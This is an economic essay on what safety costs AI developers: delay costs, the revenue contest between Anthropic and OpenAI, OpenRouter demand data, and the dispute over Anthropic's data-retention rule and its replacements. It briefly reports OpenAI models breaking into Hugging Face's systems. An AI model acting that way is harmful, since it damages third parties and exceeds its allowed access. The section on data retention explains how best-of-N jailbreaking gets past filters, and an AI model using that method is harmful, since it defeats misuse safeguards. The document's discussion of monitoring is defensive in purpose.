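Dario Amodei cites Anthropic's strict biology filters as one of the decisions that show its commitment to safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Neither estimates how much the filters cost.

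### What a month's delay is worth

Safety work can also delay a release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these decisions to an incident in which the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI said tighter security had caused "significant costs and delays".

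Published revenue allows a rough estimate of what such a delay is worth. OpenAI took in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic about $1 billion less, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. Anthropic expected nearly $11 billion in the second quarter. For Anthropic, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Revenue rises from $4.7 billion to $11 billion a quarter, an increase of $6.3 billion, or $2.1 billion a month.
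2. If a new model brings in all of that increase, releasing it a month later costs $2.1 billion in revenue.
3. If serving the extra customers costs half of what they pay, the lost margin is about $1.05 billion.

Some of the growth would have happened without a new model, so the real loss is probably lower:

| Share of the increase due to the new model | Revenue lost in a month | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|
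| 100% | $2.1bn | $1.05bn |
| 50% | $1.05bn | $0.53bn |
| 20% | $0.42bn | $0.21bn |

The revenue figures come from press reports, while the shares and the 50% margin are guesses. OpenAI's growth gives a lower maximum for what the pause cost. Its annualised revenue rose from roughly $30 billion in The Decoder's report to more than $40 billion by August, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*. Monthly revenue therefore rose by about $0.8 billion. By the same reasoning, if the two-week pause delayed a release by two weeks, it cost OpenAI at most about $0.4 billion in revenue.

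These estimates assume that customers wait for the delayed model. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic released a new version of Opus in September, a little over three months after Fable 5. If a tenth of the new business went to a rival during the delay and stayed there for three months, until the next release, the first row would grow by 0.1 × 3 × $2.1 billion, or about $0.6 billion in revenue. A month of extra testing before every release could also cut the number of releases from four a year to three. A developer can avoid this by testing one model while it trains the next, so that each model arrives a month later but the time between releases stays the same.

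The hypothetical developer in the first section lost $200 million in margin from a month's delay, which is close to the lowest figure in the table. At either of the higher figures, it would skip the test even if it had to pay for all the harm, because testing saved it only $500 million. Delay costs this high give developers a strong reason to shorten their tests.

Delay probably costs more than the computing power for safety research. Anthropic expected an operating profit of nearly $600 million in the second quarter, which implies costs of about $10.4 billion, or $3.5 billion a month. Even if it had spent all of that on research computing, 6% would be only about $0.2 billion a month. The true amount must be well below that, because Anthropic also pays salaries and runs its models for customers. Delay is probably the cost that matters most to a developer, but estimates of it depend the most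 on guesses. Anthropic can count its computing and Huang and colleagues could measure test scores, but nobody outside a company can see how much it would have earned by releasing a model a month earlier.

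## Sales, prices and funding

Anthropic markets itself on safety and now earns more than OpenAI, which looks like a counterexample to the argument that careful developers earn less. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from people who passed on what it told investors.

### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

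The table's Anthropic figures come from the company's filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The OpenAI figures come from Jin and Driebusch's *OpenAI’s second-quarter sales show tepid growth compared with Anthropic* and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's first-quarter figure is its nine-month total minus the two later quarters.

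| 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the quarter before | OpenAI's revenue | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | – | $5.7bn | – |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | 144% | $6.7bn | 18% |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | 47% | $10.0bn | 49% |
| Nine months | $33.2bn | – | $22.4bn | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud companies differently. Anthropic includes the full sale in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). This difference would explain the whole third-quarter gap only if cloud companies kept 41% of all the revenue Anthropic reports. That share seems too high, but the real gap is probably smaller than the table shows.

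Anthropic is also much closer than OpenAI to making a profit. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2 billion in charges for a donation programme. On an adjusted measure that excludes items such as share-based pay, Anthropic made 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter. OpenAI lost $1.09 per dollar of revenue on its own adjusted measure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, and OpenAI also has to cover the cost of serving the rest.

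Google, Meta and xAI are harder to compare because their total revenue is a poor measure of what customers pay for their models. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and xAI is part of the rocket company SpaceX.

Anthropic's accounts refute the strongest form of the argument, that a developer known for safety can't lead the market, but they don't show whether safety raised or lowered its earnings. If caution cost Anthropic a tenth of its potential revenue, its third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been $18.8 billion, and its actual revenue was still higher than OpenAI's. OpenAI also spends money on monitoring its models and paused training over safety concerns that summer, so the comparison isn't with a careless company.

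The timing also fits poorly with the view that safety explains Anthropic's success. In 2025, OpenAI earned nearly $3 for every dollar Anthropic earned, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning $1.70 for every dollar OpenAI earned. Anthropic had marketed itself on safety throughout, so something else must have changed. Perhaps safety came to matter more once customers trusted models with more serious work, but there is a simpler explanation.

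### Coding and business customers

Jin and Driebusch credit Anthropic's lead to Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, and to a slowdown in ChatGPT's growth. In late 2024, Anthropic's sales staff were already presenting its models to companies as more capable than OpenAI's, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic challenges OpenAI's dominance in AI coding*, and the coding company Cursor had made Claude its default model even though OpenAI had funded Cursor. The article also cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that Anthropic's share of the business market had risen from 12% to 24% while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 34%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and benefits if other buyers believe such figures, but later sales also suggest that Anthropic was gaining on OpenAI.

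The sources of Anthropic's revenue growth fit this explanation. According to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), revenue from pay-per-use customers in the first nine months of 2026 was $24.2 billion higher than a year earlier, while subscription revenue was $6.5 billion higher. Pay-per-use customers therefore accounted for nearly four fifths of the growth. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year before.

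Anthropic also reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which means that customers it had a year ago now spend about nine times as much. Its total revenue grew about thirteenfold over twelve months. If the retention figure covers all customers, roughly two thirds of current revenue comes from customers Anthropic already had a year ago. A reputation for safety might have helped to win them, but they presumably spend more now because they have found more work for the models to do.

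Safety may have helped Anthropic indirectly by steering it towards business customers. The company decided early on not to build entertainment products because it worried that they could be addictive, according to an Economist profile republished by Mint (2025). It concentrated on work instead, and by July 2025 businesses supplied 80% of its revenue. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told a technology conference in June 2026 that business was "the best spiritual fit" for the company's values, Observer reported. OpenAI, by contrast, built a huge audience of people who use ChatGPT for personal tasks and mostly don't pay.

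If this account is right, an ethical decision turned out to be very profitable. But the decision was about which market to enter, and a company with no interest in safety could have made it for the money. Its success gives rivals no reason to test their models more carefully. Anthropic also did not plan all of this success. According to the Economist profile, it built Claude Code for its own staff and put it on sale only as an afterthought.

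Anthropic also cares about ordinary consumers. Its prospectus calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home recommend it at work, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). The same article reports that two business clients supply about a fifth of the company's revenue. Because so much of the money comes from two buyers, total revenue shows little about what the typical customer wants.

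### Trust in the product

According to the Economist profile, safety "sells well" because businesses want AI that is trustworthy and reliable. This is partly true, but reliability is hard to separate from performance. A coding assistant that makes fewer errors is both safer for its buyer and better at its job, so a sale could be evidence of demand for safety or simply for a better product.

Consumer research offers little sign that Claude's users value their assistant unusually highly. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a random payment between $1 and $500 (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). Half would have accepted about $11. Frequent users wanted much more than occasional ones, but there was no statistically significant difference between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

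This is weak evidence against a safety premium. The question was about giving up every chatbot at once, so it couldn't measure how much more someone would pay for Claude than for ChatGPT. Respondents used 2.6 products on average, and fewer than a fifth used Claude. But the result is consistent with Zou's survey, in which people trusted Claude more than its rivals but few made it their main assistant.

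### Thompson's argument

In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), the technology business writer Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to pursue its business interests aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. This explanation doesn't require customers to care about safety.

According to Thompson, developers spend billions on a leading model, and then cheaper, mostly Chinese competitors imitate it. If models become interchangeable, their makers can't charge much for them, and in the long run the companies that deal directly with users hold the most valuable position. A developer therefore has good reason to sell its own applications, even when that means competing with companies that buy its models. Thompson thinks Anthropic's actions are understandable as business decisions, but that the company is unusual in how it justifies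 them.

Anthropic has been willing to compete with its customers. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that it asked the design companies Figma and Canva to partner on a new design tool, then expanded the tool shortly before release until it competed with their products. Figma withdrew. Anthropic's Claude Code had earlier overtaken Cursor, an Anthropic customer, in revenue. Anthropic said it limited Fable 5's help with building AI systems to stop rivals and foreign adversaries from using the model to improve their own technology, but some developers suspected that it wanted to keep its best technology for its own products.

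But a company doesn't need a safety mission to compete with its own customers. OpenAI competes with many of its customers through its coding product, Codex, and The Decoder compares both companies to Microsoft and Google, which favored their own applications in earlier decades. Thompson's argument is more persuasive about why Anthropic's staff are comfortable with hard competition than about why the company earns so much. If he is right, the mission raises Anthropic's revenue, but not as a reward for protecting anyone, and a rival couldn't earn the extra money by copying Anthropic's tests.

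### How demand responds to price and quality

Records of what customers buy are better evidence than descriptions of a company's character. Most of the public data on these purchases comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers use hundreds of models through one connection. Customers pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes.

*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, found that price alone explains very little about which models people use. The following figures are from its list of example models, with usage converted so that DeepSeek V3 equals 1:

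| Model | Price per million tokens | Usage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | $0.05 | 0.0002 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $0.39 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1.94 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | $34.97 | 0.0007 |

Claude Sonnet 4 cost 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but customers used it more, and they hardly used the cheapest model on the list. Across all models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. *State of AI* suggests that buyers will pay for a model that is significantly better "or has a trust advantage". It didn't measure trust, though, and more than 80% of Claude's use on OpenRouter was for programming and technology, where Claude was known to be strong.

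The 0.5 to 0.7% figure comes from comparing different models, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are, because better models cost more and their quality attracts customers whom the price alone would deter. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, reduced this problem by tracking daily changes in the same model's price across the companies that host it. They found that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%, so the host's revenue stays about the same. Part of the increase must come from customers switching between hosts of the same model, so total demand probably responds less.

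A developer may therefore be able to raise prices to pay for safety without losing much revenue. If adding monitoring raised its price by 5%, and customers responded as Demirer and colleagues estimate, it would lose about 5% of its usage and take in roughly the same revenue. But this is a short-run estimate, and customers who can't leave within a day may still leave within six months.

Any safety premium in these data can be no larger than the price gap between closed models, which only the developer and its partners can sell, and open models, which anyone can download and run. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured capability, yet they supplied less than 30% of the tokens. Many buyers therefore paid up to ten times as much for something that capability tests don't capture. That could be data protection or trust in the supplier, but it could equally be speed,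 technical support, habit, or skills that the tests miss. Demirer and colleagues don't estimate how much each factor contributes. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to Anthropic's closed models and have invested in the company.

Buyers want capable models, but only up to a point. In a later journal article, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) report that the price of a given level of capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. In a passage quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, they add that the median capability score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, so companies used the lower prices to buy better models. Still, most use in the 2025 study was of models well below the top of the range. Programmers chose models close to the best, while people who wanted translation or role-play were satisfied with weaker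 ones. A developer that gives up a little capability for safety may therefore lose few sales for uses like translation and role-play.

### Whether being first wins customers

The OpenRouter data are also relevant to what a developer might lose by delaying a release. In 2025 the top model usually kept its place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use at some point in the year. But a short lead can still bring in lasting customers. *State of AI* grouped users by the month they started with a model. About 40% of those who began using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active five months later, a far higher share than among people who joined later.

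*State of AI* attributes this to being the first model to solve a particular problem, because switching costs then discourage customers from leaving when another model catches up. This would support the claim that being first brings a commercial advantage, but only if the model does the job well. Releasing a model early would gain nothing if it couldn't do the job. The evidence is only a pattern in a few charts, though. Early users may be more committed than later ones, and even the most loyal groups lost 60% of their users within five months.

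Other findings suggest that developers lose less from a delay than they do in the race models. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that some new models take customers from competitors while others bring in new demand. In the later study with Demirer, new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mostly took customers from older Sonnet models. If such a model arrives a month late, many of its future customers spend that month paying Anthropic for the old one. A month's delay would then cost closer to the $0.2 billion in lost margin estimated above than to the $1 billion. The cost would be higher for a model that opens up a new kind of work, as Claude Code did.

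OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than a bank that has signed a contract, and most use inside large companies does not go through the marketplace. Demirer and colleagues confirmed many of their findings with data from Microsoft's cloud service. More than half of firms on that service used only one model in any given month, and most of the rest gave one model over 90% of their work. Fradkin had found that many apps used several models at once, but most firms that do this seem to be trying out alternatives.

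### The slower third quarter

In the summer of 2026, many business customers switched away from Anthropic. Among about 120,000 companies that use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of spending fell from three quarters at the start of the year to about half in September, according to *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The 70,000 customers of the payments company Ramp spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic for a few days in mid-September, before Anthropic moved narrowly ahead again. Both groups include many young technology companies, which probably switch sooner than most.

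Anthropic's growth slowed accordingly. Its quarterly revenue had risen by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and rose by $5.4 billion in the third. Observers have offered several explanations:

- **Price.** OpenAI released a cheaper range of models in June and soon cut the price of one by 80% and another by 20%.
- **Quality.** Mowshowitz writes that people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.
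- **Safety rules.** Some customers objected to Fable 5's filters, and others to Anthropic's decision to store their data for 30 days.
- **Weaker demand.** Inc. Russia (2026) reports that analysts blamed cooling business demand as well as the price war. It cites a spring survey of nearly 400 companies by Mavvrik, which sells software for controlling AI costs, in which a quarter had delayed or cancelled AI projects.
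- **Season.** Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer quarter.

Weak demand and the time of year should have hurt OpenAI too, but its growth rose from 18% to 49% in the same quarter. Anthropic's slowdown was therefore probably due mainly to competition between the two companies. Price and quality are the most likely causes, because they also explain OpenAI's recovery.

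Customers mostly cite price when explaining their choices. David Zhu, who runs the sales software company Reevo, told the Journal that Reevo was moving work to OpenAI because of cost and a wish to depend less on one supplier. David Hsu of the software company Retool said that cheaper models raise his company's revenue and that he spends about 20% less with OpenAI. He also mentioned data storage, which was a problem because of promises Retool had made to its clients. The co-founder of a video game company still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5.1 for difficult work but wanted to know how to make it cheaper. None of the three is quoted as choosing a developer because it was less likely to harm the public.

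A few executives' comments in a newspaper can't show how common each reason is, but Anthropic's response is informative because the company can see which customers leave. When it began releasing its Claude 5.5 models in late September, it promoted their lower cost and better efficiency.

The slowdown was mild by normal standards. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, reached $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier. That is 14% growth in a month, or about 48% over three months if it continued, almost exactly the third quarter's rate. So growth had stopped slowing by October but hadn't clearly recovered. Anthropic may have lost some customers in these months because of its safety rules, but nobody has published an estimate of how many.

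### What investors were paying for

A safety premium can also take the form of cheaper funding. If investors value safety, they should pay more for a share in the safer of two companies with the same prospects.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and raised more than $107 billion including private sales, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the end of its first day of trading, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though in the summer of 2025 it had been worth almost five times as much as Anthropic.

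Investors valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualised revenue, using the higher valuation, and OpenAI at about 25 times its $50 billion. The multiples would be equal if cloud companies kept about 11% of Anthropic's reported sales and that share were excluded from its revenue. These prices show no safety premium, even though Anthropic was losing far less money. The comparison is rough, because one price comes from a stock exchange and the other from a private deal, and investors may have expected OpenAI to grow faster.

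Investors also did not demand an obvious discount for the risk that Anthropic might put safety before profit. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses this on its cover, along with the fact that a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe.

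Buyers may have accepted these terms because they think safety is good for business, or because they thought the terms would rarely cost them anything. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that the prospectus uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times but gives no assurance that Anthropic will achieve that purpose. The share price doesn't show whether buyers believed in the mission. Investors did respond to business news, lowering their estimate of the company's value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to about $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances.

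Some investors mention safety. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, lists a focus on safety among the reasons for Anthropic's market position, alongside its links with cloud companies and its useful applications. But an investor's announcement partly promotes something the investor owns. The largest outside shareholders also have other reasons to invest. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, and Anthropic has agreed to spend about $110 billion on cloud computing with each.

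Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed Venture Partners, another Anthropic investor, said in the 2025 Economist profile that he expects the company's focus on safety to pay off when AI models one day go badly wrong. This treats safety like insurance. If there is a 10% chance of an accident that would make the most trusted developer worth 50% more, safety adds 5% to the company's value today. However, an accident might also frighten customers away from AI in general or lead to rules that restrict every developer. If an accident were as likely to lower the trusted developer's value by 50% as to raise it by 50%, the expected gain would be zero.

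### Funding without a product

Investors have also backed safety-focused developers that had nothing to sell. Anthropic, founded in 2021, raised hundreds of millions of dollars before it began selling access to Claude in 2023. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in June 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said that safe superintelligent AI would be its only product and that its business model would protect this work from short-term commercial pressure. It raised $1 billion that September at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and by April 2025 it had raised another $2 billion at a reported $32 billion, still without a product.

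Sutskever's company had no customers, so it couldn't have been earning a safety premium from them. Its investors were betting on what Sutskever might build, and he was famous for advances in capability. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. It had no product either, and safety was not its main selling point. Investors were evidently willing to put billions into companies led by well-known researchers from OpenAI, with or without a promise of safety.

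This funding can postpone the pressure to release. A developer with enough savings and no customers can spend an extra month on testing without losing sales. But Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, a rate at which $3 billion would last about six weeks. A developer that wants to compete at the scale of the leading companies eventually needs either revenue or investors who expect it to earn revenue.

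### Comparisons that could isolate safety

Anthropic is the only developer of its size that markets itself mainly on safety. Among developers of that size, it also has the strongest position in coding and the heaviest reliance on business customers. Revenue that seems to come from one of these features could therefore come from another, and more years of Anthropic's accounts won't separate their effects. A useful comparison would vary safety while keeping capability the same.

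Some of the records needed to measure how much buyers value data protection already exist. Several companies often host the same open model, and OpenRouter lists their prices and data storage policies. Suppose one host deletes customers' data at once and another keeps it for 30 days, but they are equally fast and reliable. If the first can charge $1.10 for what the second sells at $1 and keep as many customers, buyers value deletion at about 10% of the price. Capability can't explain the difference, because the model is identical. But this method measures only the value of protecting the buyer, not other people, because the model is equally likely to help a criminal whichever company runs it.

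To measure how much protecting third parties reduces its sales, a developer could give a random group of customers stricter misuse filters and compare their spending with everyone else's after a few months. This would show the sales lost when filters block harmless requests, but not any sales gained from a better reputation, since both groups buy from the same company and read the same news about it.

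Researchers could estimate how reputation affects sales by comparing a developer that has a public safety failure with rivals that don't, before and after the failure. Suppose that sales at all of them had been growing by 30% a quarter, and that in the quarter after the failure the affected company grows by 10% while the others still grow by 30%. Its sales are then about 15% lower than they would otherwise have been. But major models appear every few weeks, and a new release could easily cause a change of that size, so researchers would need several such failures at different companies before they could attribute the loss to safety.

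## Two safety policies that met resistance from customers

In 2026, customers objected to two of Anthropic's safety policies. One required businesses to let Anthropic store their conversations with its strongest models. The other barred the US Defense Department from using Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In both cases customers could turn to OpenAI instead, so the disputes are rough natural experiments in how buyers react to a particular safety rule.

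### Why Anthropic began storing customers' data

Many businesses with confidential data buy AI under a contract term called zero data retention, which means the developer's systems check each prompt and answer for misuse and then discard them. On June 9, 2026, the day it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic stopped offering this term for its most capable models and began keeping their prompts and answers for 30 days. Customers who already had zero data retention had to turn on storage to use the new model.

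Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get past the filters. If each version has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 300 attempts will succeed about 95% of the time. A developer that keeps the prompts can find the pattern and close the account, which it can't do if it deletes each prompt immediately.

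Spying and extortion campaigns can also spread over many sessions. Aleah Houze, who heads product policy at OpenAI, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Stolen passwords and keys pose a similar problem, because a thief's requests may each look ordinary.

The rule mostly served third-party safety, since the likely victims of such attacks are other companies and the public. It also gave customers some protection against thieves using their accounts, but customers lost some control over their own confidential information. Anthropic's employees could not read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could open those that automatic systems had flagged. Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak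 Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. The users in Zou's survey would have paid most to avoid this kind of human review.

Anthropic argued that it had to keep data "for a meaningful period of time", but as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out, it did not argue that this period had to be 30 days. A shorter period might not have satisfied many customers anyway. For example, a bank that has promised its clients to keep their data away from outside companies would break that promise however briefly Anthropic stored the data.

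### Customers who declined the model

PYMNTS reports that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because storage would have exposed its private questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* states that many businesses turned the model down, but gives no number.

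Companies in regulated industries often accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the model. According to Help Net Security, they would have had to notify their own customers that Anthropic held their data, rework contracts, and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Many also work under rules about who may see legal documents or reports on drug safety. They could accept their own staff reviewing suspicious conversations, because those employees already had the necessary clearance and training.

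Some customers supported the rule. Anthropic's announcement, as copied in the Hacker News thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, includes endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. Anthropic chose which statements to publish, so they show only that opinion was divided.

Customers who objected could also stay with Anthropic and use a different model, which limited the revenue it lost. The rule did not apply to its older models, and Anthropic said it would not impose the same requirement on the latest version of Opus, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Suppose that a bank spends $10 million a year on Claude and would spend $15 million if it could use Fable 5. The rule costs Anthropic $5 million in revenue if the bank stays with Opus, and $15 million if the bank moves all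 its work to a rival with a comparable model and no storage requirement.

In a risk report in mid-August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This is a clear statement of the race-to-the-bottom argument. A company has some reason to exaggerate its sacrifices in a document about safety, but Anthropic had already taken the risk, and OpenAI announced its response within a week.

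### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's replacement

On August 19, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep zero data retention, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Software would look for patterns across a customer's requests, while the text stayed on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer held. OpenAI would receive a signal about the type of misuse, but its staff would not see the conversation. OpenAI also said that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had forced customers to let their supplier keep sensitive material, an obvious reference to Anthropic.

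A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was preparing something similar. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that the two companies had arrived at "the same solution", according to The Stack. Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1 and opened it to eligible customers as a public test on November 23. It works as follows:

1. Prompts and answers go to storage in the customer's own cloud account, under encryption keys that the customer controls, and stay there for 30 days.
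2. Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs, occasionally scans them for 15 minutes at a time for signs of an attack.
3. If it finds something suspicious, it opens a "Safety Case" that lists the type of harm and the conversations involved.
4. The customer's security team reads those conversations and reports back to Anthropic, which receives an alert but not the text.

The details of the scans come from *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz), and the details of the Safety Cases come from *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi).

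Between September and November there was also a temporary arrangement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable until the new system was ready. The full sequence for a customer of this kind was:

| Arrangement | Where conversations stay | Monitoring across requests | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
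| Zero data retention, on models before Fable 5 | Nowhere | No | Nobody at Anthropic |
| June rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Yes | A few approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Temporary option from September | Nowhere | No | Nobody at Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, for 30 days | Yes | The customer's staff |

### Whether competition weakened the safeguard

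For eligible customers, Anthropic dropped the safeguard and later brought it back in another form. The gap lasted at least 12 weeks, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed the temporary option in late November. Filters still checked each request during the gap. But Anthropic's own reasoning was that effective detection requires stored data, so it was monitoring these customers less well than it thought necessary. The extra risk was probably modest, because Anthropic chose who was eligible and limited the option mainly to companies' internal use.

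For third parties, the new system's one clear advantage over the June rule is that more customers will accept it. Monitoring helps no one if the customers it is meant to cover have gone to another supplier. The system also suits cases where a key has been stolen or an AI agent has gone wrong, since the customer has the most reason to stop the activity.

It suits other cases less well. If a company's own managers were using Claude to plan an attack, the alert would go to them and to Anthropic, but Anthropic couldn't read the conversation to find out what had happened. If an attacker used keys stolen from five companies, the evidence would be split across the five companies' storage, and Anthropic could connect it only through the alerts and other metadata it receives. The June rule had neither weakness, because Anthropic or its cloud partners held all the conversations and Anthropic's reviewers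 could open them.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticized both companies' systems. It objected that a promise that employees can't see the data doesn't cover the company's software, which must decrypt the text to scan it. It also complained that neither company had defined what counts as unsafe or published an independent audit. OpenAI has since released a technical paper on its design, which answers part of the complaint.

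Customer pressure would probably have produced something like Enterprise Frontier Safeguards even without OpenAI's offer. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes Anthropic as backing away after customers objected and OpenAI made its offer. But according to the Bloomberg report that PYMNTS summarises, Anthropic had been working on the replacement with regulated customers for months, so it must have started before August 19. Anthropic says more than 100 customers contributed to the design.

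The temporary option looks more like a response to a rival. Anthropic offered it 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, before it had a replacement for stored data. The timing doesn't prove the motive, but if Anthropic had been worried only about privacy, it could have kept asking customers to wait for the new system, as it had since June.

OpenAI also moved closer to Anthropic. It had previously checked each exchange separately for customers with zero data retention, and it added monitoring across requests. Under its developer terms, OpenAI can now withdraw zero data retention from specific customers on written notice. It may also store and read those customers' flagged conversations where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. This is some evidence for a race to the top, because OpenAI adopted a safeguard with the same purpose as Anthropic's but without the part that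 customers disliked. It is uncertain whether OpenAI did so because of Anthropic. Houze attributed the change to the risks of more capable models, which both companies could see for themselves.

The simple version of the race to the bottom therefore predicts only the middle of this episode, when a rival declined to follow and Anthropic relaxed its rule. Customers objected to who held the data, not to the detection of cyberattacks as such, so a different design could satisfy them and preserve most of the protection. A rule that took away something customers wanted the model to do would be harder to redesign.

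### What the storage rule cost in sales

No published figure shows how much revenue the storage rule cost, and an unrelated event makes the amount almost impossible to estimate from sales. On June 12, three days after the rule took effect, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all customers to comply with new US export restrictions. The model returned on July 1, according to *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026). Customers had therefore been able to use it under the strict rule for only about nine weeks before the temporary option arrived.

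Two investors told the Financial Times that the withdrawal slowed revenue growth in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*. Any effect the storage rule had on sales that month is hard to separate from the effect of the withdrawal. In July, with the model back and the rule still in force, Anthropic gained market share among Ramp's business customers. It lost share in September, after it had relaxed the rule and OpenAI had cut its prices.

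This timing suggests that the rule was not the main reason for Anthropic's slower third quarter. But Ramp's customers include many young technology companies, and the rule mattered most to banks, hospitals and law firms. Some of these might have bought much more if they could have used Fable 5, and those lost sales would hardly show in Ramp's data. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses the storage problem in its October share prospectus.

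According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic also admits in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt them. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Keeping a cautious bank on an older model may therefore cost little for the first month or two, but the loss grows as other customers move their spending to newer models.

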